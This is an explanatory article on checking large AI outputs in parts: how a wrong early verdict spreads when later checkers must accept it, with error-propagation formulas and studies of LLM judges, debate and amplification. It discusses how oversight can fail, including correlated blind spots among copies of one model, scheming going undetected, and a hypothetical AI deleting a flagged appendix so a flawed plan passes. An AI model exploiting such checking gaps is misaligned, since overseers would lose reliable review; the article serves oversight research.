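# How early errors spread when an AI output is checked in parts and earlier verdicts are fixed

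## How a large AI output is checked in parts

Checking in parts is a way to review AI-generated work that is too large for one person or model to examine at once, such as a long proof, a codebase or a report of several hundred pages. The organiser divides the work into pieces, gives each piece to a separate checker (a human expert, a language model or sometimes a program) and combines the results into a decision on the whole. A *local check* is a checker's judgment on one part of the output, made without examining the whole. A *verdict* is the recorded result of that check, such as pass or fail.

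The parts of a long work usually depend on one another. A checker who reaches chapter nine may need to know whether chapter two is sound. Under some schemes, the judgment someone has already made about chapter two is a *fixed verdict*, which later checkers must accept as a premise and may not change. This saves a good deal of labour, but a mistake in an early verdict can pass into later ones even when the later checkers reason correctly from what they have.

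### Why reviewers divide the work

Mathematicians were reviewing work in parts long before AI wrote any of it. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic units that make up finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Readers get through a proof of that size one article at a time, and the articles rely on results that someone else has already accepted.

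AI systems now produce work on this scale in weeks. In October 2026 Axiom, an AI company that works on mathematics, released a version of the same proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step without a human reader. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Most AI output has no such automatic checker, so people or models have to judge it.

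Human reviewers are already struggling to keep up in software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many completed code changes per engineer. The company reached that target in ten months, and the load on each reviewer also doubled. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, so this measure showed no damage from the thinner review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written changes in popular code repositories had either no recorded review or review by other agents alone, although maintainers may look at a change without leaving a record.

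The work of checking a large output needs to be divided even when one strong model does all of it. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that grades or accepts another system's output. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) found in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* that when a judge must return many verdicts in a single call, it gives some of them with barely any checking.

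### Factored cognition, amplification and debate

*Factored cognition* is the idea of solving a problem through many small tasks, each done with little knowledge of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research nonprofit Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who return their answers immediately. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the next layer holds 10,000. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of assistants could solve.

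*Iterated amplification* is a training method based on the same idea. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks that no human can perform or judge directly. A human splits a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the model and composes an answer from the replies. The model then trains on the composed answers until it can produce them on its own, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next round. One of the paper's examples is a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The human can divide the question until each piece depends on only a few isolated facts, without having to read the document. Another example is a proposed transit system, where separate copies estimate the costs or the service to different groups of residents and the human weighs the results.

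When a large output is divided for checking, the checks have to cover how the parts interact as well as each part. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. One subtask covers attacks on the servers, another covers attacks on the routers, and a third covers how the two attacks might interact.

Christiano and colleagues' experiments used five toy algorithmic problems and a hand-written program in place of the human, so they do not show whether people can divide real work this way. When the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer.

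In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it partly for answers too long to show a human, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of an economic policy. The debaters show the judge small passages and follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle. In a first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. Later tests, reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate can beat advice from a single AI when the judge cannot see the decisive passage, with smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate relies on the opposing debater finding the flaw,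 which an AI under review may be able to hide.

Neither amplification nor debate calls for fixed verdicts. In amplification, the human reads the subanswers and then decides what to do with them, and each debate is a separate contest. Fixing verdicts is an addition to this line of work, and the early experiments do not test it.

### A hospital moves its records

Suppose an AI system writes a long plan to move a hospital's patient records to a new computer system, and three people check it.

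The records checker reads the section on copying and passes the claim "every record is copied before the switch" (P). The appointments checker reads the section on scheduling and passes the claim "if P, then Q", where Q is "no appointment is lost". The appendix checker reads and passes a technical appendix containing a report that the move does lose appointments (not Q).

Each verdict looks reasonable by itself, but they cannot all be correct, because P and "if P, then Q" together imply Q, and the appendix contains the claim that Q is false. The table lists every combination of truth values for P and Q. In it, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, which is the standard reading in logic.

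| Every record copied first (P)? | No appointment lost (Q)? | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Appendix |
| Yes | No | Appointments |
| No | Yes | Records and appendix |
| No | No | Records |

Every row contains at least one wrong verdict, and logic alone is not enough to tell which row applies. The records checker may have missed the entries that nurses made on the last evening. Appointments may be stored in a separate booking system, so copying the records does not cover them. Or the report in the appendix may be a miscount.

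An *overlap* is a claim or passage that falls within two or more local checks. Here P is an overlap between the records check and the appointments check, and Q is one between the appointments check and the appendix check. The records check and the appendix check have no overlap. Any two of the three verdicts can be true together, so a supervisor would find the conflict only by comparing all three at once.

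### Three uses of an earlier verdict

The appendix checker comes last, with two passes already on file. What happens next depends on the standing of those passes.

If checkers *ignore* earlier verdicts, the appendix checker judges the appendix on its own evidence and passes it. The contradiction then stays in the record, where a later reader can find it. But a checker who needs an earlier claim has to establish it again. In the worst case, where each of 20 parts relies on all the parts before it, checkers make 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 judgments instead of 20.

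If the scheme treats earlier verdicts as *hints*, the appendix checker sees both passes and may disagree with them. A good checker will notice the clash and report it, but a hurried one may defer to the recorded verdicts.

If the scheme holds earlier verdicts fixed, the appendix checker must accept both P and "if P, then Q". Q follows, so the checker must fail the appendix. The record is now consistent, and nobody has repeated any work. But if the bottom row of the table is the true one, the hospital has rejected an accurate warning because of a mistake in a different section.

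Fixing a verdict is stronger than assuming a claim is true for the sake of argument. Ought (2020) used the weaker approach, having some judges assume that certain subclaims were true while other judges tested them.

Several recent systems for mathematics come close to treating earlier verdicts as fixed. In *HERMES* (2025), a language model sends single proof steps to Lean. The model is told to treat the steps that Lean marks correct as reliable and to pass along statements it has already proven. The agents in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) retrieve verified theorems and proofs to build on.

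The closest working example checks proofs written in ordinary language, without a Lean program to confirm the verdicts. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes an AI agent that splits a proof into steps and labels each one open, verified or flawed. The agent marks a step verified when it can write out the reasoning in full and support every outside theorem used. It marks a step flawed when it can point to a definite fault, such as a contradiction with steps already verified. A step that depends on something still open is only "conditionally closed", so that an unsettled claim isn't treated as settled.

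When the agent labels a step flawed, the label gets a second look and the agent may withdraw it, but a verified label gets no second audit. Sun lists that audit as future work. If the agent wrongly verifies an early step, a later, correct step that contradicts it is at risk of being labelled flawed.

The agent judged 18 of 21 research-level proofs correctly, rejecting all 10 invalid ones and accepting 8 of the 11 valid ones. A simpler method that read the proofs sentence by sentence, without the labels or the rules about sources, also got 18 right on average, but accepted one invalid proof. Sun compared whole methods and did not test a version where the agent could revisit its verified steps, so we cannot tell from these scores whether keeping earlier verdicts fixed helped or hurt.

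The benefit of keeping settled results in a shared record is easier to see in a large project. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that AI agents at Anthropic, working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at first lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. They finished in under two weeks once they had a platform with a graph of theorem statements and a plain-language description of each, which let them find and reuse earlier work. The agents also got new coordinating software, so the improvement can't be credited to the graph alone. Reusing earlier work was also far safer there than it would be in a hospital plan, because Lean had already checked whatever the agents reused.

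The classification of finite simple groups shows the danger of building on an accepted argument that may contain an error. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) describes as a key theorem in the classification. The flaw is nearly 40 years old, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. No rule had fixed the verdict on the argument, so any mathematician could have reopened it. The theorem turned out to be true, and the Lean version proves it by another route. Later work that relied on the theorem was lucky that the flawed argument had not led to a false result.

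### Own errors and inherited errors

A verdict can be wrong because the checker made a mistake or because the checker reasoned correctly from an earlier verdict that was wrong. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, make the same distinction for steps in a mathematical solution. They define a "native error" as a fault in the step itself, such as a miscalculation, and an "accumulation error" as a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a wrong premise. To distinguish the two, the researchers link each step to the earlier steps it needs, check its logic using only those steps, and then follow the links to find valid steps that rest on wrong premises.

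In the bottom row of the hospital table, some records were never copied and appointments do go missing. The records checker makes an error of its own by issuing a *false pass*, a verdict that accepts a faulty part. The appointments checker makes no error, since "if P, then Q" can be true whether or not P is. Under fixed verdicts, the appendix checker then rejects an accurate appendix. This is a *false alarm*, a verdict that rejects a sound part, and the appendix checker inherits the error from the earlier false pass. A more careful appendix checker would have done the same, because the rules permit no other conclusion, so better late checkers would not have saved the warning.

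A checker's *own error rate*, *e*, is the chance that it errs when every earlier verdict it relies on is right. Its *carry-over rate*, *t*, is the chance that its verdict is wrong when an earlier verdict it relies on is wrong. A careful checker that must accept every earlier verdict can have a very low *e* and a *t* close to 1. A checker that may question earlier verdicts will often have a lower *t*, but it has more work to do.

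Errors in earlier answers can carry into later ones even when the earlier answers are not treated as final. In Christiano and colleagues' amplification experiments, the combined answers to harder questions were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers to questions one level easier, because each combined answer needed several correct subanswers. This happened even though the program combining the subanswers could return a question mark when they conflicted.

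## How far one wrong verdict spreads

A wrong verdict does more damage when later checkers rarely recover from it and when many later verdicts rely on it. A short calculation using the checkers' own error rate *e* and the carry-over rate *t* quantifies both effects.

### A chain of verdicts

In the simplest arrangement, each checker relies only on the verdict just before. Let w(i) be the chance that verdict number i is wrong. The first checker inherits nothing, so w(1) = e. After that, a verdict can go wrong in two ways. The previous verdict may be wrong, which has probability w(i−1), and the checker then errs with probability t. Or the previous verdict is right and the checker makes an error of its own, with probability e. Together:

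w(i) = t × w(i−1) + e × (1 − w(i−1))

If e is 2% and t is 0.9, the second verdict is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.8%. Putting each result back into the formula in place of the first 2% error probability, and its complement in place of 0.98, gives the probability that the next verdict is wrong.

| Carry-over rate (t) | 5th verdict wrong | 10th verdict wrong | 20th verdict wrong | Limit for a very long chain | Average number wrong in the first 20 |
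|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 33% | 100% | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 12% | 15% | 17% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.5 |

Twenty independent checkers would make 0.4 wrong verdicts in total, on average. When t is 1, no later checker recovers from an inherited error, so the twentieth verdict is right only if all twenty checkers avoid errors of their own. When t is below 1, some checkers reach the right verdict despite a wrong premise, and the error rate levels off at e / (1 − t + e). A run of wrong verdicts then averages 1 / (1 − t) verdicts, which is ten at t = 0.9 and two at t = 0.5.

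In a long chain, lowering t can therefore prevent more errors than lowering e. Starting from t = 1, halving e to 1% cuts the twentieth verdict's chance of error from 33% to 18%. Halving t instead cuts it to 4%, but gives the later checkers more work.

More careful checkers still help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the t = 1 case to estimate how long a task a language model can finish without a mistake. If every step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects errors, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. This chance falls below one half at step 35 with 98% accuracy per step, and at step 69 with 99% accuracy. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the number of steps a scheme can run before an error becomes more likely than not.

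The value of t depends on the output as well as on the checker. In the hospital plan, the appointments verdict was correct despite the false pass on the records. Even if every checker obeys a rule against questioning earlier verdicts, t stays below 1 when some later parts don't depend on the disputed point. If only half of the later parts depend on it, t averages about 0.5.

### When many verdicts rely on one

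An early definition in a proof, or a basic function in a codebase, may support dozens of later parts. Suppose each verdict feeds three others, over three further levels, so that 3, 9 and then 27 verdicts depend on the one at the top. If the top verdict is wrong, it makes 3t verdicts wrong on the next level, on average. Those make 9t² wrong on the level below, and 27t³ on the last. The total, counting the original error, is

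1 + 3t + 9t² + 27t³

This comes to 8.1 wrong verdicts at t = 0.5 and 2.2 at t = 0.2. At t = 1, all 40 verdicts are wrong. The formula leaves out new errors that later checkers make on their own.

An error spreads to more verdicts at each level, on average, if t (the chance that a wrong verdict makes a given dependent wrong) multiplied by the number of dependents per verdict is above 1, and it fades if the product is below 1. With three dependents each, the threshold is t = 1/3. At t = 0.2, the average total number of wrong verdicts never exceeds 2.5, however deep the tree goes. At t = 0.5, the average total reaches 171 after ten further levels. A verdict with 30 direct dependents makes more than one of them wrong, on average, once t passes 1/30, so even a checker that catches nearly all inherited errors gives limited protection there.

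How far an error spreads can differ a lot from the average by chance. At t = 0.5, if each of the three dependent verdicts inherits the error independently, there is a one in eight chance that none does. In an infinite tree, the error would die out about 24% of the time and otherwise keep spreading.

Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is This Correct?*, proved similar thresholds for a growing body of knowledge such as a scientific literature. In their model, each new unit builds on one existing unit and is more likely to build on one that many others already build on. Anything that descends from a false unit is also false. With probability p, a new unit triggers a check of its ancestry, up to k steps back. If the check finds an error, it marks every unit on the path from the error to the new unit as false, and no later unit builds on them.

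In the simplest version, which starts with a single error and adds no new ones, the error's effects always die out if p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5. If p is 1/4 or less, they may survive forever. If checks go back only two steps, the error can survive at any p below 1. The paper leaves open what happens between 1/4 and 6/7. Rare checks can help if they go deep enough. With p = 1/4 and checks of 26 steps, false units may persist, but the largest connected group of them shrinks to a negligible share of the whole.

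When verdicts are fixed, checkers don't go back over earlier units, so they lose the mechanism that removes errors in this model. The model's checks are also better than real ones, since they never mark a sound unit as false. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (2023) extends the model to units that build on several earlier ones, as most parts of a large AI output do. Each additional premise is another chance to inherit an error. If a verdict relies on ten others, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

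### False passes and false alarms

Many reviews reject the whole output if any part fails. Under that rule, one false alarm is enough to reject a sound output, whether or not it affects later verdicts. If 20 sound parts each have a 2% chance of a false alarm, 33% of sound outputs fail even when the checkers work independently. If a false alarm spreads to the parts that depend on it, the output is still rejected, but repairing it takes more work. In the branching example at t = 0.5, whoever repairs the output would have to go through about eight parts instead of one.

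A false pass matters only if every other checker also passes the output. Suppose an output has three faulty parts, each with its own checker, and each checker misses a fault 10% of the time. If the checkers work separately, all three faults get through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose each checker relies on the previous verdict, and a checker that receives a false pass misses the fault in its own part 90% of the time. The probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%, so linking the verdicts removes most of the protection that three separate checks provide.

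An inherited error can also change type, as when the false pass on the hospital's records led to a false alarm on the appendix. A rule that rejects the plan for any failed part then gives the correct result, because the plan does lose appointments, but the appendix is wrongly recorded as the reason. If the AI system deletes the appendix and resubmits the plan, every remaining part passes, and the hospital approves a plan that still loses appointments.

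Systems that check mathematical reasoning one step at a time can also identify the wrong step as the source of an error. They test each new step against the problem and the steps already accepted. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step they reject may come after the real mistake, because a plausible early error becomes suspicious only when its consequences appear. Whoever repairs the output should therefore check the parts before the first failed one as well as the failed part itself.

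### How steady the two rates are

The formulas treat e and t as constants. Most of the evidence on whether they are constant comes from AI systems doing a task. A checker only judges finished work, so its error rates could be higher or lower. None of the studies below required a checker to accept a verdict it was given.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's error rate can rise after it has seen its own mistakes. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

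Long histories are hard for language models even without errors, so the researchers isolated the effect of errors by rewriting the histories to contain chosen shares of wrong answers. The more errors a model saw in its past answers, the less accurate it was at turn 100, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They scored each addition against the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline did not come from starting with a bad number. In the chain, this means that e rises once errors appear in the record. An LLM judge that reads earlier verdicts could have a similar problem, perhaps by anchoring on their scores.

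Larger models coped better with long histories but were still vulnerable to self-conditioning. Two things helped:

- **Reasoning before answering.** Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning.
- **A shorter history.** Models that saw only the most recent turns kept going for longer. This suits a running total, where the last value is all that matters, better than a proof that relies on a definition from chapter one.

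Asking the models to check their own earlier answers did not reliably fix the problem. Some Gemma models improved at first, then ran out of room for text. The thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) followed up with a task that separates the model's own error rate (e) from its carry-over rate (t) unusually well. Qwen3-8B, without thinking, worked through a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one. Left alone, it made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, and it was still off by ten when measured 16 to 20 steps later. So e was close to 0 and t was close to 1. Serval had asked the model to carry the previous number forward, which makes the task resemble a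 fixed verdict more than most experiments do.

All 20 runs recovered within two steps when a line stating the correct count was added before every message. A single reminder worked less well. In a harder version, with irrelevant text before each message, 15 runs went wrong and then received one reminder. Eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. The experimenter knew the correct count and supplied it. An organiser who suspects an early verdict is wrong doesn't have the correct answer to supply and would have to judge the part again.

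The share of errors that carry over can also vary from one stage to the next. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a series of financial reports written by four AI agents. The researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer turned them into prose, and the reviewer checked the result for consistency. About 95% of the wrong figures survived the analyst, 71% of those survived the writer, and 92% of what remained survived the reviewer. The agents may have left out some of the wrong figures without noticing they were wrong.

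The planted errors became harder to find later in the process. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the reviewed report. This part of the study does measure checking, although the judge had no earlier verdicts to rely on. An invented cost is easier to question as a bare number than as a percentage in a paragraph about supply chains. In a scheme with fixed verdicts, a later checker may therefore struggle to catch an early error even if the rules allow it to try.

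Automatic number checks after every agent left 16.2% of the planted errors in the final reports, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 60.7% with none. This comparison overstates the benefit of checking early, because the final check could flag an error but not correct the report.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had seen something similar with whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries until one remained for the entire book. Human raters judged each intermediate summary against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so an error lower down counted as fact at the next level. The finished book summaries scored well below those from any of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues put this down to errors accumulating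 at each level, though the top-level task may also have been harder in itself.

One example comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. Someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model was given only that passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only the summary would have had no reason to object.

### Recovering from wrong results, and failing with right ones

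A language model does not always follow a wrong intermediate result, even when the prompt presents it as settled. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write a roadmap of intermediate goals for each of 354 mathematics problems. They then gave a smaller model eight attempts at each problem with different kinds of help.

| Help | Problems solved at least once | Share of attempts that succeeded |
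|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 10.6% |
| Roadmap | 123 | 14.5% |
| Roadmap and wrong intermediate answers | 119 | 13.7% |
| Roadmap and right intermediate answers | 140 | 19.5% |

The prompt described the intermediate goals as solved and told the model to use the results. If the model had done so, the wrong answers should have spoiled most of its attempts. But it did almost as well with them as with the roadmap alone, so it must often have ignored or corrected them. The wrong answers seemed to affect stronger models even less. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved only three more problems when given right answers than when given wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

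The wrong answers came from other problems, so some were probably easy to recognise as out of place. A mistaken verdict on a hospital plan would look more plausible. Still, the result suggests that a capable checker may keep t low by quietly ignoring an instruction to trust earlier results. A scheme that enforces its fixed verdicts removes that protection.

The study's main finding is that models can fail a problem even when nothing upstream is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested six models and counted the problems where each model could solve every intermediate goal separately but never the whole. These made up 33–48% of the set, depending on the model, even though some attempts gave the model the roadmap and all the right intermediate answers. The researchers call this the *composition gap*. Removing likely grading errors lowers the range to 24–37%.

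These failure rates don't apply generally, because the researchers chose problems that one model had failed as a whole but could solve in parts, and some of the roadmaps left out a necessary step. The researchers also gave another small model all the intermediate answers for 18 cases they had labelled as genuine failures to combine the parts, and it solved 16 of them at least once. Even so, the chain formula uses the same e for every verdict, and the gap is a reason to expect a higher e wherever a checker has to combine several earlier results.

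### Errors with a common cause

In the chain formula, errors spread only from one verdict to the next. But checkers can also be wrong together because they share a weakness. For example, two copies of the same language model may miss the same kind of fault in unrelated parts.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this is a serious problem for AI systems that do safety research. Copies of an agent share weights, training data and training methods. Human reviewers share biases, and research papers share assumptions. In the paper's example, ten studies each give evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden goal. The ten studies would be reassuring if they were independent, but if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all fail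 at once.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how strong such links are, but even a moderate one can make it far more likely that every checker misses the same fault. Suppose ten checkers each miss a certain fault 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it once in ten billion cases. If half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all ten miss it about 5% of the time.

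When false alarms share a common cause, fewer sound outputs may be rejected. In the earlier example of 20 sound parts, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, independent errors cause 33% of sound outputs to be rejected. If the false alarms always occurred together, only 2% would be rejected, although the average number of false alarms per output would be the same. An organiser who uses 20 copies of one model may therefore see fewer sound outputs rejected and take this as a sign of quality, even though the risk of passing a faulty output has gone up.

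Shared causes of error also make t hard to estimate from past reviews. When two verdicts are wrong together, the later checker may have inherited the error, or both checkers may have made it for the same reason. If the later checker inherited it, allowing that checker to question the earlier verdict could help. If both made it for the same reason, the later checker will look again and confirm the mistake.

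Comparing checkers in pairs may not expose the problem, because a group of results can be linked even when no two of them are correlated, as Bowkis and colleagues note. They also argue that existing methods for splitting up oversight, including debate and iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain judgments with correlated errors. Developers train AI systems to win human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and an e measured on ordinary mistakes may be too low.

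A majority vote among several checkers lowers e only to the extent that their errors are independent. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, warns that AI workers who inherit the same premise or source may all repeat one error, so that a large majority reflects a single mistake. A fixed verdict gives every later checker such a premise. If five checkers must all accept the false pass on the hospital's records, they may reject the appendix unanimously, and their vote will be no evidence of whether the records were copied.

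## Dividing the output into checks

An organiser who divides a large output has to decide how much each checker should judge and how much each should read. A checker with too many decisions to make neglects some of them, while one with too little context may misunderstand its part even if it judges carefully. Either problem raises the checker's own error rate, *e*, even before earlier verdicts affect its judgment.

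In the hospital plan, someone with 100 claims to check might skim the claim about records that nurses enter late in the evening. Someone who reads only the scheduling section might approve a Friday start for the new appointment system without knowing that, according to another section, the old system shuts down on Thursday.

Akinwande and colleagues give a formula that can express both problems. The chance that a checker catches a fault is

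ρ × g × h

Here ρ is the chance that the available evidence can reveal the fault. The factor g falls when the checker has too little time or computation for each decision, and h falls when it has more decisions than it can handle. If ρ is 0.95 and g and h are both 1, the checker misses 5% of faults. If overload cuts h to 0.8, it misses 24%. Removing context until ρ falls to 0.76 has the same effect, even with h at 1.

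### Too many decisions

To test the effect of load, Akinwande and colleagues gave LLM judges the same evidence but different numbers of decisions. Their main test used PaperBench, a collection of AI attempts to replicate research papers, which experts had graded against long lists of specific criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 graded one attempt with 116 criteria in three ways:

- One call judged all the criteria.
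- One call judged all the criteria with a larger budget and an instruction to work through them one at a time.
- A separate call judged each criterion.

Every call saw the full attempt, and no call saw another's verdict, so the experiment tests e but not the carry-over rate.

The researchers compared the judge with the experts using *Cohen's kappa*, which gives credit only for agreement beyond what chance would produce:

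kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people labeled the same AI outputs and agreed on 90.4% of the labels. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa was (0.904 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.808.

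The table gives the judge's kappa for all 116 criteria and for smaller samples of them.

| Criteria to judge | One call per criterion | One call | One call, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.599 | 0.632 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

If chance agreement was about 50% here too, the judge disagreed with the experts on roughly 11% of the 116 criteria in separate calls and 20% in a single call. Dividing the work would then have nearly halved e. But separate calls already did better at eight criteria, and the single call did little worse with 116 than with eight, so the table shows no clear point at which the judge became overloaded.

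The researchers intended the larger budget to match the combined budget of the separate calls. But in this test they capped the single call's output at 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while each of the 116 separate calls could produce up to 1,500. A verdict on one criterion may need far fewer than 1,500 tokens, so it is unclear how unequal the budgets were in practice.

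A stricter single call also did poorly on a long list. The researchers required the model to fill in a table with a supporting quote and a verdict for every criterion. With 16 criteria, this did about as well as dividing them into groups of four (0.671 against 0.690). With 116 criteria, it scored 0.570, against 0.743 for dividing them.

Overload can produce false alarms as well as false passes. On two other PaperBench attempts, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to report which criteria it had checked. On one attempt, it reported checking only 16% of the criteria, and it marked as failed 74% of the criteria that the experts had passed. On the other, the figures were 27% and 88%. A model's report of its own work is weak evidence, but the false alarms were measured by comparing the model's verdicts with the experts'.

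The number of decisions a judge can handle varies with the judge and the material:

- **Legal work.** Opus 4.8's agreement with expert lawyers fell from 0.672 with four criteria per call to 0.538 with twenty. The judge had to consult contracts with a median length of 34,000 tokens.
- **Clinical trials.** Experts had answered 22 questions about possible bias in each trial. Asking one question per call raised the agreement of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, from 0.340 to 0.416. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 gained nothing clear.
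- **Coding sessions.** Peng and colleagues tested six judges on records of AI coding work that averaged 49,400 tokens. All six lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by ten points or more. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, the changes were small and mixed.
- **Easy fact checks.** Akinwande and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 whether Wikipedia supported 30 facts from a short biography. It scored 0.638 in groups of four and 0.634 in one call with the larger budget.

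Dividing the work as finely as possible can be wasteful. On the attempt with 116 criteria, Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.860 when it judged the criteria in groups of 32, against 0.734 with one criterion per call and 0.697 with all of them together. The groups also used about one twenty-third as much input as the single-criterion calls, because every call includes the whole attempt. Seeing related criteria together may have helped the judge interpret each one. But the same judge scored only 0.729 on samples of 32 criteria in another run, so some of the advantage may be luck. Grouping can also affect the verdicts, since Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Judged in Company* that verdicts can change with the other items in the prompt.

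### Too little context

In 2020, Ought tested a more restrictive arrangement in which each human judge saw only a small piece of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a *claim tree*, with subclaims to support the main claim and short quotes to support each subclaim. A second expert added quotes as counterevidence.

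Each judge saw one step of the tree, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. One weak step was enough to reject the main claim. Judges who saw the top step treated the subclaims as assumptions rather than fixed verdicts.

The experiment covered 49 trees, 24 of them with true main claims. When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance. With trees of depth 2, which had both subclaims and quotes, the process accepted 11 claims, and 10 of those were true. Its *precision*, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 0.91, but its *recall*, the share of true claims it accepted, was only 10 out of 24, or 0.42.

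Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. The best rule took something close to the lowest estimate for each step and rejected the tree if that estimate was below 23%. A less extreme rule, using the 25th percentile and a cut-off of 50%, had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50. The result for a new set of claims would therefore probably be lower than 0.91.

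A whole tree is rejected if even one step is judged weak, which helps explain the low recall. The trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges wrongly reject 19% of sound steps, independently of one another, they reject nearly 60% of true claims, about the share that Ought observed.

Ought also studied nine false passes under the less extreme rule. In one, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and the rest of the review made this clear, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But the second expert had only about 200 characters for a rebuttal, and no quote that short was enough to disprove the claim.

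Ought describes a general pattern in which a quote can make a false claim look more than 60% likely when the full review would make it less than 10% likely. Judges who read the same quotes more carefully would probably make the same mistake. In the formula, the missing context lowers ρ, and making fewer decisions does not raise it.

In eight of the nine cases, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. For example, the claim in one tree was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. One subclaim covered the film's politics and another covered the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Nothing connected the two, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut a claim only with quotes, which made it hard to point out missing evidence.

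LLM judges can also overlook missing material. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that judges did better when they had a list of concrete facts to look for and gave a separate verdict on each. A list of about 62 facts worked much better than one of about 25, but not clearly better than one of about 39.

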